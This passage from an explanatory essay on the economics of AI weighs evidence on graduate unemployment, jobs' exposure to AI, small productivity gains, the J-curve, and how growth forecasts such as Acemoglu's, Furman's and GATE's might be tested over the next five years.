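Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment among the newest graduates in the summer of 2026, when they were looking for work. It did not jump from earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people who had not been to college. The same was true when they counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Their result doesn't rule out the 19% gap, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer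 and takes a job in a shop is still employed. But it does suggest most of those affected have found something else to do.

Economists also disagree about which jobs AI affects. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of jobs' exposure to AI. Lichtenberg reports that measures of what AI could do in theory showed higher exposure than records of how people use it, and that they differed most for jobs widely considered at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

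### How fast progress and small gains fit together

AI can improve quickly without raising productivity much if few firms know how to use it. Furman divides firms into those that have not really started, those still spending time on learning, and perhaps 10% that have found large gains. Acemoglu's formula gives a rough idea of what that implies. If AI can help with 40% of work, as Arnon estimated, 10% of firms use it well, and they save 14.4% of the cost of each task, then

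40% × 10% × 14.4% = 0.6% higher TFP

This is close to Furman's guess of half a point in total, though the match is partly luck because he was describing labor productivity. If every firm used the same AI equally well, the gain would be ten times as large, even without further progress in AI.

Firms that are still learning to use AI can temporarily lower measured productivity. If a company with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work to set up AI systems, it makes 5% less with the same number of hours, and the statistics don't count the new systems and skills as output. If the five later return and everyone produces 15% more, productivity ends up 15% above where it started. Economists call this fall and rise a J-curve. It is a plausible account of 2026, but it could be used to excuse any disappointing number, so it is useful only if it includes a date by which productivity should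 rise.

The small gains so far support Acemoglu's and Arnon's forecasts for the next few years. They count against GATE's default run, in which growth reaches 23% in 2027. They are weak evidence for or against the models of Korinek and Suh and of Erdil and Besiroglu, in which fast growth begins only once AI can do nearly all work. AI's rapid improvement is a good reason not to base forecasts beyond a few years on a fixed list of tasks, but it doesn't show how quickly firms will hand tasks over to AI.

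Employment among young workers has fallen where AI replaces people but not where it assists them, which fits the task models fairly well. Base pay has hardly responded. That fits Korinek and Suh's main model less well than their extension, in which wages fall only as firms add compute.

Over the next five years, economists should be able to tell some of the forecasts apart. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the statistics, whereas the extra percentage point a year that Furman expects would make output per hour about 5% higher. To judge the models with AGI, economists can track how much of an AI system's work employers accept without repairs and what that work costs.
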